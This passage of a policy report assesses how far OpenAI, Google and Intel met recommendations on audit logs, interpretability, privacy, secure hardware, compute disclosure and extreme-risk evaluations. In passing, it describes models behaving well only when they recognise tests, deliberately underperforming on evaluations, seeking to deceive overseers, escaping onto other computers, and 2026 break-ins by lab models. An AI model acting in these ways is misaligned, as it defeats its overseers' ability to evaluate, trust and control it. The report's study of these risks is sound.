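The draft is weaker on the false confirmation. To explain what the Act means by traceability, CEN refers to "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning", enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The hospital's agent might pass both checks, since it was the right version and was updating a medicines list as intended. Its log would show the ticked box only if the provider had foreseen that an agent might confirm its own orders and had chosen to log such confirmations.

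Brundage and colleagues also asked for audit trail standards to be free, so that they would have the most effect. Germany's standards institute sells the draft of ISO/IEC (2025) from €76.70. Google can easily afford that, but the European draft relies on it and two other standards, and a university researcher or a patients' group may not want to buy them all just to check what a company should have recorded.

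The verdict on this recommendation for OpenAI, Google and Intel is **not addressed to labs**. The recommendation called for industry to take part, so the three companies could still have helped, but their role in the drafting is unclear. CEN attributes its draft to a joint technical committee, JTC 21, and that attribution doesn't show whether any lab's employees worked on it. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more transparency about how these standards are made (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

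### The labs' own logs

The Act's logging duties fall mainly on whoever provides or uses a high-risk system, and a general-purpose model such as GPT or Gemini isn't high-risk merely because a hospital could use it. The company that sells an agent to the hospital would have to design the log. But that company can record only the information it has access to, so it depends on the lab for details such as the exact model version.

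Labs offer some help with this. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a free software kit for building agents, released in March 2025, records the model's outputs, its tool use and handoffs of tasks between agents. These records cover most of the entries in the warfarin table. Recording is on by default, but developers can turn it off, and it is mainly meant to help them find bugs, so an investigator who suspected the developer would want something closer to DeepMind's ledger.

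Labs have also shown some of their internal logs to outside evaluators. But the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models suggest that recording events is easier than recognising misbehaviour in the records, because both companies had evidence of it that they at first overlooked or failed to understand.

### Interpretability

A log can record that an agent ticked a box, but not what inside the model caused this. Interpretability researchers try to find the cause by studying the model's internal calculations. One common method is to look for patterns of activity that correspond to a concept, such as deception, then strengthen or suppress them to see how the model's behaviour changes.

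Brundage and colleagues say a good explanation must give people enough insight to judge how the model reached its answer, and must be faithful to what the model did. The second requirement is harder, because researchers who knew what a model was doing wouldn't need the explanation. A clear but false explanation could be worse than none, since it would give people unjustified confidence in the system. The recommendation therefore called for research focused on risk assessment and auditing.

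Anthropic has come closest to carrying out the recommendation. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, includes interpretability tests done before the model's release. The model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test, so it may have behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal patterns connected with recognising artificial situations, and in some tests the model then misbehaved more often.

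The finding is useful because it casts doubt on the model's good results in ordinary tests, and nobody could have discovered it by reading the model's answers. But it isn't conclusive, because suppressing a pattern can disturb other things in the model, and some of the extra misbehaviour may have had a different cause.

OpenAI has also supported research of this kind. In June 2025 its researchers found a pattern in a model that became more active when training on bad advice in one narrow subject made the model behave badly in others. They called the pattern a "misaligned persona". Adjusting it made the model behave better or worse, and the researchers suggested that developers might use it as an early warning during training. OpenAI's later arrangement with Goodfire has a similar purpose. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large set of free tools that outside safety researchers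 can use without asking permission to examine the inside of Google's open Gemma models.

OpenAI and Google both carried out this recommendation, which required them only to support research relevant to assessing risk. It didn't require them to use the results when deciding whether to release a model. Intel's work on interpretability is too unclear to judge. Anthropic, the comparison case, went further by using the research in a release.

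### Privacy-preserving machine learning

Brundage and colleagues described three main techniques for protecting the data or models involved in AI. With **federated learning**, people's phones or organisations' computers each train the model on their own data and send back only the changes to the model. **Encrypted computation** lets a model work on data that stays encrypted, but this takes much more computing. **Differential privacy** adds random noise so that the result reveals very little about any one person. The techniques complement each other, because a model trained on people's phones can still memorise private data and repeat it later.

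A survey about an embarrassing habit shows how the noise works. Each person tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is true. But if a share *p* of people have the habit, about *p*/2 + 1/4 should say "yes", so 35% "yes" answers would imply that about 20% have it.

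The number ε (epsilon) measures the strength of the protection. One person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*^ε. In the survey, someone with the habit says "yes" with probability 3/4 and someone without it with probability 1/4, so the factor is 3 and ε is about 1.1. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise.

Google has done the most of the three coauthoring companies. The 2020 report recommended that developers support open-source projects including TensorFlow Federated, which Google had created. Google also uses federated learning with differential privacy to train the models that suggest the next word on its phone keyboard. In September 2025 it released the weights of VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained from the start with differential privacy.

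VaultGemma has this protection, with an ε of at most 2, so one passage can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to about 7.4. The protection applies to each passage of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) rather than to each person, so the model can still learn a fact that many passages in the training data mention. Google found that VaultGemma was about as capable as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Few customers would accept a chatbot that far behind, which helps to explain why labs don't train their leading models this way.

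Google developed, shared and used such tools, so the verdict is at least **carried out in part**. It is unclear whether Google carried out the rest of the recommendation, which was that the tools include measures of performance against common standards. Brundage and colleagues had hoped for benchmarks that covered the whole range of techniques, and a company can't create a common standard alone.

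The verdict for Intel is also at least **carried out in part**. Intel developed and shared nGraph-HE, software for running models on encrypted data, which was also on the 2020 report's list of projects. It is less clear whether Intel used it in its own products.

There is too little information to judge whether OpenAI carried out this recommendation. It is unclear whether the company uses these techniques internally or has released tools for them, and it would be unfair to treat that uncertainty as proof that it did nothing.

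### Secure hardware

Encryption usually protects a model in storage and in transit, but the chip has to decrypt the model before running it. A secure enclave protects the model then by isolating it from the rest of the machine. The chip can also use "remote attestation", signing a statement with a secret key so that someone elsewhere can verify which software it is running. Brundage and colleagues thought that combining the two could one day guarantee that a model never leaves a particular chip, which would make it much harder to steal.

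When the paper was written, machine learning could already run in an enclave on an ordinary processor. In one experiment, each pass through the training data took 12.9 minutes with the protection and 12.3 without it, and accuracy fell from 92.4% to 90.8%. Those losses were modest, but the largest models need specialised chips, which still lacked enclaves, and designers would have to pay to develop the protection again for each new chip design. Researchers had also already broken some of the assumptions behind enclaves.

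The main gap began to close in 2022, when Nvidia announced the H100, an AI chip with protected execution built in. An AI chip works alongside a general-purpose processor, and Intel's Trust Domain Extensions isolate the software running on that processor, so the two technologies can protect a model together. Google went further in November 2025, when it launched Private AI Compute, which handles some requests from people's phones on Google's own AI chips, inside a protected environment that the company says even its own engineers can't look into.

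In May 2024 OpenAI called for much the same thing as the 2020 report. Its post *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* listed six security measures that OpenAI thought advanced AI would need, starting with trusted computing for AI chips. OpenAI wanted each chip to have its own cryptographic identity, so that a developer could encrypt a model's weights for particular chips and a thief who copied the files couldn't run them. It said trusted computing for AI chips still needed research and investment, four years after its employees had helped to recommend it.

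Google and Intel **partly carried out** the 2020 recommendation. Both built relevant protection, though how much of it came from work with academics is uncertain. OpenAI's post helped make the case, but it only called for research, and the recommendation was to develop security features or best practices. There is too little evidence for a verdict on OpenAI, because it doesn't design most of the chips it uses and companies seldom describe how they secure their data centres. Anthropic contributed to best practices in June 2025, when it and the security company Pattern Labs published design principles for running models on protected hardware and described how such a system could fail.

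## Compute: reporting its use and sharing it with academics

The last two recommendations of the 2020 report also concern hardware. Brundage and colleagues asked one or more AI labs to measure the compute used for a single project, and they asked governments to buy more compute for academics. One detailed disclosure from any lab would have met the first request, and they never asked labs to supply universities with compute. People often confuse the two requests and blame AI companies both for hiding their compute and for keeping it from universities.

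### How to count training compute

Researchers usually measure compute in floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. To estimate how many it took to train a language model, they multiply its number of parameters by the number of tokens it processed in training, and then by six.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper in which OpenAI introduced GPT-3, explains where the six comes from. When a model processes a token, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training also requires calculating two sets of adjustments from the model's error, each taking about as much work as the first step, which adds four more operations per parameter.

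The largest version of GPT-3 had 174.6 billion parameters and read 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.746 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.14 × 10^23 operations

A machine performing 10^15 operations a second would complete 8.64 × 10^19 in a day, so it would need about 3,640 days, or ten years, to train GPT-3. The threshold in California's SB 53, 10^26 operations, is about 320 times the number needed to train GPT-3.

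This estimate excludes attention, the step in which a model relates tokens to one another, because attention typically took less than 10% of the total compute. It also covers only one successful training run. OpenAI trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3 as well, which add about 14% by the same formula. Failed runs and early experiments would add more, but the formula can't show how much.

Brundage and colleagues wanted a lab to account for as much of a project's compute as was feasible, and more precisely than anyone had before. They knew this would be difficult, because chips mix 8-bit and 64-bit calculations, which make very different demands on the hardware, and a project may use several kinds of chip or build on a model that someone else has trained. A pilot would show whether labs could overcome these problems and agree on a standard.

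The simple formula has also become less reliable since 2020. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Labs now also use a lot of compute for later stages, such as generating artificial training data and teaching models to reason. An estimate based only on pretraining could therefore be far too low for a recent model.

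### The industry's counting rules

The Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft announced in 2023, has recommended a common method for counting training compute. Its *Issue Brief* allows developers either to use a formula or to multiply the time their chips ran by the chips' maximum speed. It counts all operations equally, whatever their precision, and accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%.

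The two methods can give quite different answers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the training time of the larger model, whose weights OpenAI released, at 2.1 million Nvidia H100 chip-hours. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 16-bit operations a second, so the chip method gives about 7.6 × 10^24 operations, or 24 times as many as GPT-3. But chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If these ran at 40% of their maximum speed, a reasonable guess, the true figure would be nearer 3 × 10^24. Outsiders would need the exact number of training tokens to check this with the formula.

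The Frontier Model Forum also tells developers to leave out compute spent on discarded versions of a model and on calculations repeated only to save memory. That makes sense when compute is used as a rough guide to what a model can do, as the Forum intends, because a discarded version contributes nothing to the finished one. But Brundage and colleagues also thought that an auditor might compare the compute a lab owned with the compute it had reported for a project, and so discover undisclosed work. To do that, the auditor would need to know about the discarded versions too.

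Even a complete figure would need checking. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses how hard it is to verify declared training runs, let alone find undeclared ones.

### From disclosure to secrecy

OpenAI published its estimate of GPT-3's training compute in May 2020, a month after the report came out, and five of the report's OpenAI coauthors had worked on the GPT-3 paper. Such figures remained common for another two years. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists the training compute for several models from Google and DeepMind.

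| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 (2020) | OpenAI | 175 billion | 3.14 × 10^23 |
| Gopher (2021) | DeepMind | 280 billion | 5.46 × 10^23 |
| LaMDA (2022) | Google | 137 billion | 5.54 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | DeepMind | 70 billion | 5.63 × 10^23 |
| PaLM (2022) | Google | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | OpenAI | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
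| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Google | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| o3 (2025) | OpenAI | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Chinchilla was only a quarter of Gopher's size but took slightly more compute, because it was trained on about four times as much text. A model's size alone is therefore not enough to determine how much compute it took.

OpenAI stopped publishing its models' training compute with GPT-4. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* it withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". OpenAI certainly had a good idea of the compute used, because the same report describes how it predicted GPT-4's final performance on one measure from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much. In the charts of these predictions, OpenAI set GPT-4's compute to 1, so readers can compare the models' compute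 but can't tell how much any of them used.

Competition is the more convincing of OpenAI's two reasons. A rival could use a compute total to estimate roughly how much it had to spend to catch up, though nobody could learn from it how to build the model. OpenAI also said it planned to give further technical details to third parties who could advise it on how to weigh secrecy against openness. Brundage and colleagues had likewise suggested that auditors might see compute figures that the public couldn't.

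Google's record on energy was similar. In 2021 researchers at Google and the University of California, Berkeley, estimated the energy used to train five large language models, four of them Google's. They based their estimates on the number of chips, how long the chips ran and how much power they drew, and urged other researchers to publish such figures. Their estimate for GPT-3 was 1,287 megawatt-hours. In August 2025 Google published another detailed study, which put the median text request to its Gemini app at 0.24 watt-hours. That study covered the use of Google's models but not their training.

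### What the Transparency Index records

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of the index, scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose about their main models. It used 100 yes-or-no indicators, nine of which concern compute. The average company scored about 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the fall may be due to a harder test, because this edition replaced or changed most of the indicators and made some of them stricter. It kept the compute indicators largely the same.

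| Disclosed for the company's main model? | OpenAI (o3) | Google (Gemini 2.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute for the final training run | No | No |
| Compute including experiments | No | No |
| Training time | No | No |
| Type and number of chips | No | Type only, so no point |
| Who provided the compute | No | Yes |
| Energy, carbon emissions and water (three indicators) | No | No |
| How the company divided compute between teams | No | No |

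OpenAI therefore scored zero out of nine and Google scored one. Anthropic also scored zero, and Intel wasn't assessed. OpenAI did disclose that it had increased the compute for one stage of o3's training tenfold, according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*. As with GPT-4, the baseline for that comparison is unknown.

In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google endorses the Frontier Model Forum's method for counting compute but declines to publish the resulting figure. It argues that competitors or attackers could combine the figure with other details to work out how it builds its models. This argument has some merit, since a formula links compute, model size and the amount of training data, and anyone who knows two of them can calculate the third. But companies need to report only one significant figure for the index, such as 5 × 10^25, and Google doesn't publish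 the size of Gemini 2.5 or of its training data either, so a rounded total would reveal very little.

Google's explanation for not disclosing the energy used in training is weaker. Google said it was not yet technically feasible to measure this precisely and consistently across different AI systems, and that no standard method existed. But the index accepts estimates, and Google's researchers had published some in 2021. And the lack of a standard was what the 2020 recommendation was meant to fix.

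Two companies, IBM and Writer, disclosed all the compute information covered by the index. IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, of which only $2 million went to the final pretraining run. At Writer, the final run accounted for about 80% of the cost. An outsider who knew only the cost of the final run could badly misjudge the total, which is a good argument for the comprehensive accounting that Brundage and colleagues wanted. But IBM's model is small, so its disclosure doesn't show that a frontier lab could be equally open without helping its rivals. Wan and colleagues observed that developers are most secretive about the models thought to have used the most compute.

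The indicator on how a company divides its compute may matter most for safety. Brundage and colleagues thought employees could better ensure that their organisation acted responsibly if they knew where its compute went. OpenAI promised 20% of its compute to its team on long-term risks, and a published breakdown would have let outsiders check whether the team received it.

### Is one early disclosure enough?

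The recommendation called for only one detailed study. If OpenAI had published one in 2020, it would have met the recommendation despite its secrecy about GPT-4 three years later.

The GPT-3 estimate wasn't such a study, because OpenAI used a simple formula to compare models in a chart, left out the compute used in its experiments, and didn't discuss whether other labs could adopt a more exact method. The simple method did spread. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) still uses it, for example, along with the unit of one petaflop per second for a day. But it takes the definition from a January 2020 paper, so the method was published three months before the report recommended a more exact one.

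OpenAI **carried out the recommendation in part** by publishing an estimate and the calculations behind it, and later joining an industry body that wrote common counting rules. Google also **carried it out in part** and probably came closer, because in its 2021 study it used data from real hardware and argued for wider reporting. Neither company is known to have accounted for all the compute used in a project, including failed experiments. The verdict for Intel is **not carried out**, but this matters little because one willing lab would have been enough.

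Labs and governments have nonetheless benefited less from this than the authors hoped. In 2020 labs often published how much compute they used, but they had no standard way of counting it. They had a standard by the end of 2025, but by then the leading labs had mostly stopped publishing the figures.

### Why the authors turned to governments

Brundage and colleagues wanted academics to have more compute because academics usually have no financial interest in whether a company's claims turn out to be true. They gave four examples of what researchers could do with it:

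1. Build open-source alternatives to commercial AI systems.
2. Run their own copies of commercial models, which might reveal problems that remote testing misses.
3. Use AI to search automatically for failures and hidden biases in other AI systems.
4. Repeat a lab's training run to check how much compute it really needed.

GPT-3 shows why academics needed help getting compute. OpenAI discovered that a bug had left some test material in the model's training data, which can inflate its scores. Retraining the model on corrected data would have cost too much, so OpenAI estimated the effect by other means. A university could not have afforded to repeat the run either.

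The authors called companies' own programmes for academics "not a reliable long-term solution", since their size would depend on the companies' fortunes. Such programmes could also weaken academics' independence, because a professor whose next project depends on a company's support has some incentive not to embarrass it, even if the company never asks for anything in return.

They left it to governments to decide whether to buy computing time in bulk or build their own machines. They also warned against relying too heavily on one supplier and acknowledged that the money might do more good elsewhere.

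### Public programmes

Governments in the United States, Britain and the EU have all since set up programmes of this kind.

| Programme | Scale | Position at the end of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US National AI Research Resource | A government task force proposed $2.6 billion over six years | A pilot had been running since January 2024; the National Science Foundation had offered up to $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version |
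| UK AI Research Resource | Isambard-AI in Bristol cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips; Cambridge has a smaller machine | In use; the government planned to expand the programme twentyfold by 2030 |
| EU's EuroHPC | JUPITER in Germany has about 24,000 Nvidia chips | JUPITER opened in September 2025; 19 "AI Factories" were to give companies and researchers access to computers and support |

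The American programme is the furthest from its original plan. The pilot combined time on existing government computers with donations from companies, so it depended partly on the kind of support Brundage and colleagues considered unreliable. Britain and the EU built large new machines, although the EU's AI Factories are meant for start-ups at least as much as for academics who want to check a lab's claims.

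Public computers can reproduce the leading models of 2020 quite easily, but not those of 2026. By a rough estimate, if every chip worked on nothing else and averaged 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or 40% of its maximum, Isambard-AI could repeat the training of GPT-3 in about 40 hours. Training a model at California's threshold of 10^26 operations would take Isambard-AI almost 18 months and JUPITER about four months.

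Reproducing an older model is still useful. In 2022 an international group of researchers used Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, to train BLOOM, an open model about as large as GPT-3. This was the first use on the 2020 list, and public money made it possible.

### What the labs gave

AI companies had no obligation under the 2020 report to help academics with compute, but OpenAI and Google have both done so.

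| Programme | What it offers | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 in API credits per researcher | Credits last 12 months; OpenAI reviews applications every three months |
| OpenAI's Codex open source fund | $1 million in total, with up to $25,000 in API credits per project | For open-source software projects |
| OpenAI's NextGenAI (March 2025) | $50 million in research grants, compute funding and API access | For a group of 15 research institutions |
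| OpenAI's donation to the US pilot | Up to $1.25 million in access to its models | Up to $1 million for research on safety, evaluation and social effects; the rest for historically Black and other minority-serving colleges |
| Google's Gemini Academic Program | API credits and higher usage limits | For academics in supported countries; Google reviews applications monthly and can withdraw credits at its discretion |
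| Google's TPU Research Cloud | Free time on Google's own AI chips | Google expects researchers to share their results |

Google, Intel and Anthropic were also partners in the US pilot. In February 2025 OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* mentioned the company's own cybersecurity grants and the Frontier Model Forum's $10 million AI Safety Fund as further sources of money for researchers.

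The sums vary widely, so it helps to compare one with the cost of an experiment. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) tested how well GPT-3 and other models learn from a handful of examples, and it cost $2,826.73 in OpenAI API fees. A $1,000 grant would have covered about a third of that. The price of a given amount of text has since fallen a great deal, so the same experiment would now be much cheaper. But models that reason at length produce far more text for each question, and a researcher testing an AI agent on long tasks could use up $1,000 quickly.

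The conditions attached to research credits matter as well as the amounts. The Transparency Index gave Google a point for explaining who could apply for credits and how often it reviewed applications. OpenAI didn't get the point because it hadn't disclosed how it chose between applicants or when they could expect a decision. A researcher planning to criticise OpenAI would want to know both. Google can withdraw credits at its discretion, which raises a similar concern, though this right may exist mainly to prevent abuse of the scheme.

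### Using a model and rebuilding one

Most of these programmes give researchers API credits, which let them send questions to a company's model and study the answers. That is enough to measure how often the model makes things up or treats some groups of people worse than others. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that outsiders could run such tests without much compute of their own.

API credits don't let researchers look inside the model or retrain it with one change to see the effect. Suppose a company claims that its model is safe because it removed dangerous biology papers from the training data. To test this properly, a researcher would need to train two models, one with the papers and one without, and compare them.

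*Pythia* (2023) gives an idea of the cost. Its researchers trained open models in eight sizes for studying how language models change during training. Training one model of each size took a total of 136,070 hours on Nvidia A100 chips. The team trained two versions of every model and then had to retrain them all, which brought the total to 544,280 hours, or more than $1 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, took 510 hours, so $1,000 would not quite pay for training it once at that price. The largest, with 12 billion, took 72,300 hours and was still far smaller than GPT-3.

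A company can reduce these costs by publishing a model's weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and Google with its Gemma models. Researchers can then examine the model directly and need compute only to run or adapt it. They still can't repeat the original training without the data, so they can't check what the company says about how it built the model. Evaluators such as METR sometimes get deeper access, but only if the company agrees.

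Google's TPU Research Cloud and the compute funding in OpenAI's NextGenAI come closer to the 2020 report's aim, because researchers can use them to train their own models. EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, used Google's programme in 2021 to train GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. GPT-J was a real contribution to independent research, made with compute from one of the company programmes that the report described as too unreliable to depend on.

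The recommendation on academic compute is rated **not addressed to labs** for OpenAI, Google and Intel, but all three gave some help anyway. OpenAI has mostly given researchers access to its own models, with NextGenAI as the main exception, while Google has also given researchers the means to build their own.

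## Google DeepMind and the 2023 paper on model evaluation

A paper that Google DeepMind's own staff led in May 2023 is a fairer test of the company than the earlier reports, neither of which lists a DeepMind author. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) explained how developers should test their most advanced models for the ability to do enormous harm, and how the results should affect what they did next.

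Ten of the 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, including the first two. Jade Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo were at OpenAI, and Jack Clark was by then at Anthropic. The paper's recommendations, which are non-binding like those of the earlier reports, are therefore a fair test of all three labs, though mainly of Google DeepMind.

### Dangerous capabilities and alignment

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" defines extreme risks as those that could cause harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or comparable disruption to society, such as a war between states. It proposes two kinds of evaluation to look for such risks.

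A **dangerous capability evaluation** measures whether a model can do things that could lead to extreme harm. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine such capabilities, including exploiting flaws in software, manipulating people, helping to build weapons, and escaping onto other computers and running copies of itself there. Google DeepMind was already working on a test of manipulation, a game called "Make-me-say". The model has to get a person who doesn't know about the game to say a particular word in conversation.

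An **alignment evaluation** measures whether a model tends to use its capabilities for harm. Testers might look for signs that it seeks power, resists shutdown or pursues goals that neither its developer nor its users gave it.

A well-behaved model can still be dangerous if someone misuses it. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" therefore suggested that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if it would be capable of causing extreme harm if it were misused or misaligned. Releasing such a model would require very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that it behaves as intended.

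"Model evaluation for extreme risks" predicted that alignment would be harder to test than dangerous capabilities. A model's statement that it doesn't mind being shut down is weak evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent the shutdown.

### From test results to decisions

The results were meant to govern four areas of a developer's work:

1. **Training.** Before a large training run, the developer tests smaller or earlier models for warning signs and tries to predict the results for the new one. It repeats the tests during the run. If the results are worrying enough, it delays or pauses training, studies the cause, and then changes its methods or trains a weaker model instead.
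2. **Deployment.** The developer, outside researchers and independent auditors test the model before release. The developer uses the results to decide whether to release it and with what safeguards, then widens access gradually as it gathers evidence that the model is safe. It keeps testing afterwards and can withdraw the model at any time. Powerful models that only the company's own staff use may need the same checks.
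3. **Transparency.** The developer tells other developers or regulators about worrying results. It can also share its risk assessment before release, including its reasons for thinking the release is safe.
4. **Security.** The developer protects a dangerous model against thieves, its own staff and the model itself, for example by restricting the model's access to networks and preparing to cut it off quickly.

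Shevlane and colleagues wrote that sufficiently concerning results "should warrant" delaying or pausing a training run, but only that developers "could" share risk assessments before release, and the recipient might be an auditor rather than the public. Their reason for caution about publishing was that a competitor that learns how capable an unreleased model is might rush to release its own and spend less time on safety.

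The 2023 paper ends with four recommendations for frontier developers. Developers should research and build model evaluations. They should write internal policies for running the evaluations, reporting the results and responding appropriately. They should support outside research, for instance by giving researchers access to models. They should also educate policymakers and take part in discussions about standards.

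### Google DeepMind's tests and thresholds

Google DeepMind built the evaluations that the 2023 paper recommended. In March 2024 Mary Phuong and her colleagues published tests of persuasion and deception, hacking, self-proliferation and a model's ability to reason about itself. They found early warning signs in the first Gemini models but no strong dangerous capabilities. Later papers from the lab added tests for cyberattacks and for the skills a model would need to deceive its overseers. The AI Agent Index, a survey hosted at MIT, records that Google DeepMind used the later tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 and concluded that the model had not crossed the company's thresholds in either area.

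Google DeepMind first published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. The framework sets thresholds, called "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. This filled an important gap in the 2023 paper, which had not specified what level of capability was too high.

The third version followed in September 2025. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, explain that before releasing a model that reaches one of these levels, the company reviews a "safety case", a detailed analysis showing how it has reduced the risk to a manageable level. The new version extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research, and added a threshold for harmful manipulation. In April 2026 the lab added lower "tracked" levels to help notice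 less extreme risks sooner.

Google DeepMind tests its own models, decides whether they have reached a threshold and judges its own safety case. Shevlane and colleagues had suggested that a lab could set up an evaluation team independent of the people building the models. Google DeepMind's current framework has a section on governance, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who considered evidence up to June 2026, still found it unclear who could halt a release independently of the company's executives. They saw a similar problem at OpenAI, whose leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. The reviewers gave Anthropic a B-minus for its safety framework, OpenAI a C-plus and Google DeepMind a C. All three labs got a C-plus for risk assessment.

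Besides using its own red team, Google has outsiders test its models, but it has often not named them. The AI Agent Index found that Google mentioned external raters for the Gemini app without identifying them. When Google did the same for Gemini 3, a writer on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog couldn't understand why. An institute that isn't named can't publicly confirm or dispute what a company says about its findings, so readers have only the company's word that the tests were any good.

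### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025. It called this version experimental and published no model card with it. On 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the omission appeared to break promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits.

According to *Google's AI safety promises under scrutiny after Gemini report* (Bazmi, 2025), the first card appeared on 17 April. It was six pages long, and Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, called its information on safety evaluations "meager". Google replied that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate" and promised a more detailed technical report later.

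Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, explained that Google would publish one technical report for each family of models, and only after making the family generally available. The general release and the longer report came in June, nearly three months after the public first got access to the model.

In August 2025 a group of British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust. A company spokesperson replied on 29 August that it was fulfilling its public commitments, and that Gemini 2.5, like its other models, had gone through "rigorous safety checks", some of them by Britain's AI Security Institute and other outsiders (Fortune, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*, 2025).

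This reply mostly doesn't address the lawmakers' objection, which was to the delay in reporting. A company can test a model thoroughly before release and still report the results late. Google's schedule made sense only if an experimental version or a preview didn't count as a release. Shevlane and colleagues defined deployment as making a model available for use, for example in a product or through an API, and by that definition Google had deployed Gemini 2.5 Pro in March.

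The paper's recommendations on publication are less strict, however. A lab that showed its risk assessment to a government institute in time, and to the public later, would have done much of what the paper recommends. Google may have done this, but it didn't say in its reply what the institute saw or when. The delay is therefore a more serious breach of Google's public promises than of the paper's recommendations.

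### Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

Google published the model card for its next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, more promptly. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a dated list, shows that the card was ready on 18 November 2025, the day the model was released. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) contains more information than earlier cards, and Google DeepMind published a separate report assessing the model against the lab's safety framework.

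The framework also has "alert thresholds", which are meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in early 2026 but not the critical level. Google kept its safeguards in place and released the model.

Google announced Argon, the first Gemini 4 model, on 30 September 2026 and gave access to trusted cyber defenders first (Kanchwala, 2026, *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*). Google released it generally on 13 October, and the model card was available by then.

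Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages, while the first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card had six. It covers both kinds of evaluation from the 2023 paper. On capabilities, it assesses weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and manipulation, with independent testing in each area. It also considers whether Argon recognised tests and deliberately did badly on them. On alignment, it examines whether the model cheats or oversteps its instructions. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though the model was automating some parts of the work.

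Google restricted access to its next model, Carbon, more explicitly. On 28 October it gave Carbon only to selected cyber defenders in its Fairwind Program, promising a wider release "as soon as possible", once it had gathered feedback and improved the guardrails (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*). Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary testing of unreleased models (TrustList, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). It made Carbon generally available on 10 November, but limited a specialised version with fewer guardrails to the programme (Franzen, 2026, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*).

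This is close to the gradual release that Shevlane and colleagues recommended. Google also didn't name a date in advance, which fits their advice that labs avoid firm promises about release dates because a bad result might force a delay. It is less certain whether Google documented Carbon in time. On 5 November, a week after the first defenders were due to get the model, Google's list still had no card for it, but Google may have added one by the time the public got access five days later.

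### Late and missing cards at OpenAI and Anthropic

Google wasn't the only lab to publish late in 2025, as the dates for six models show.

| Model | First access | First model card or system card |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 17 April 2025 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 |
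| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | Cyber defenders from about 30 September 2026; general release on 13 October | By 13 October 2026 |

OpenAI's deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, is arguably a worse case than Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI published the system card about three weeks after paying customers began using the product. That delay was about as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but the findings were more alarming. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of 12 companies' policies, quotes OpenAI's warning that models like deep research, before safeguards, were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

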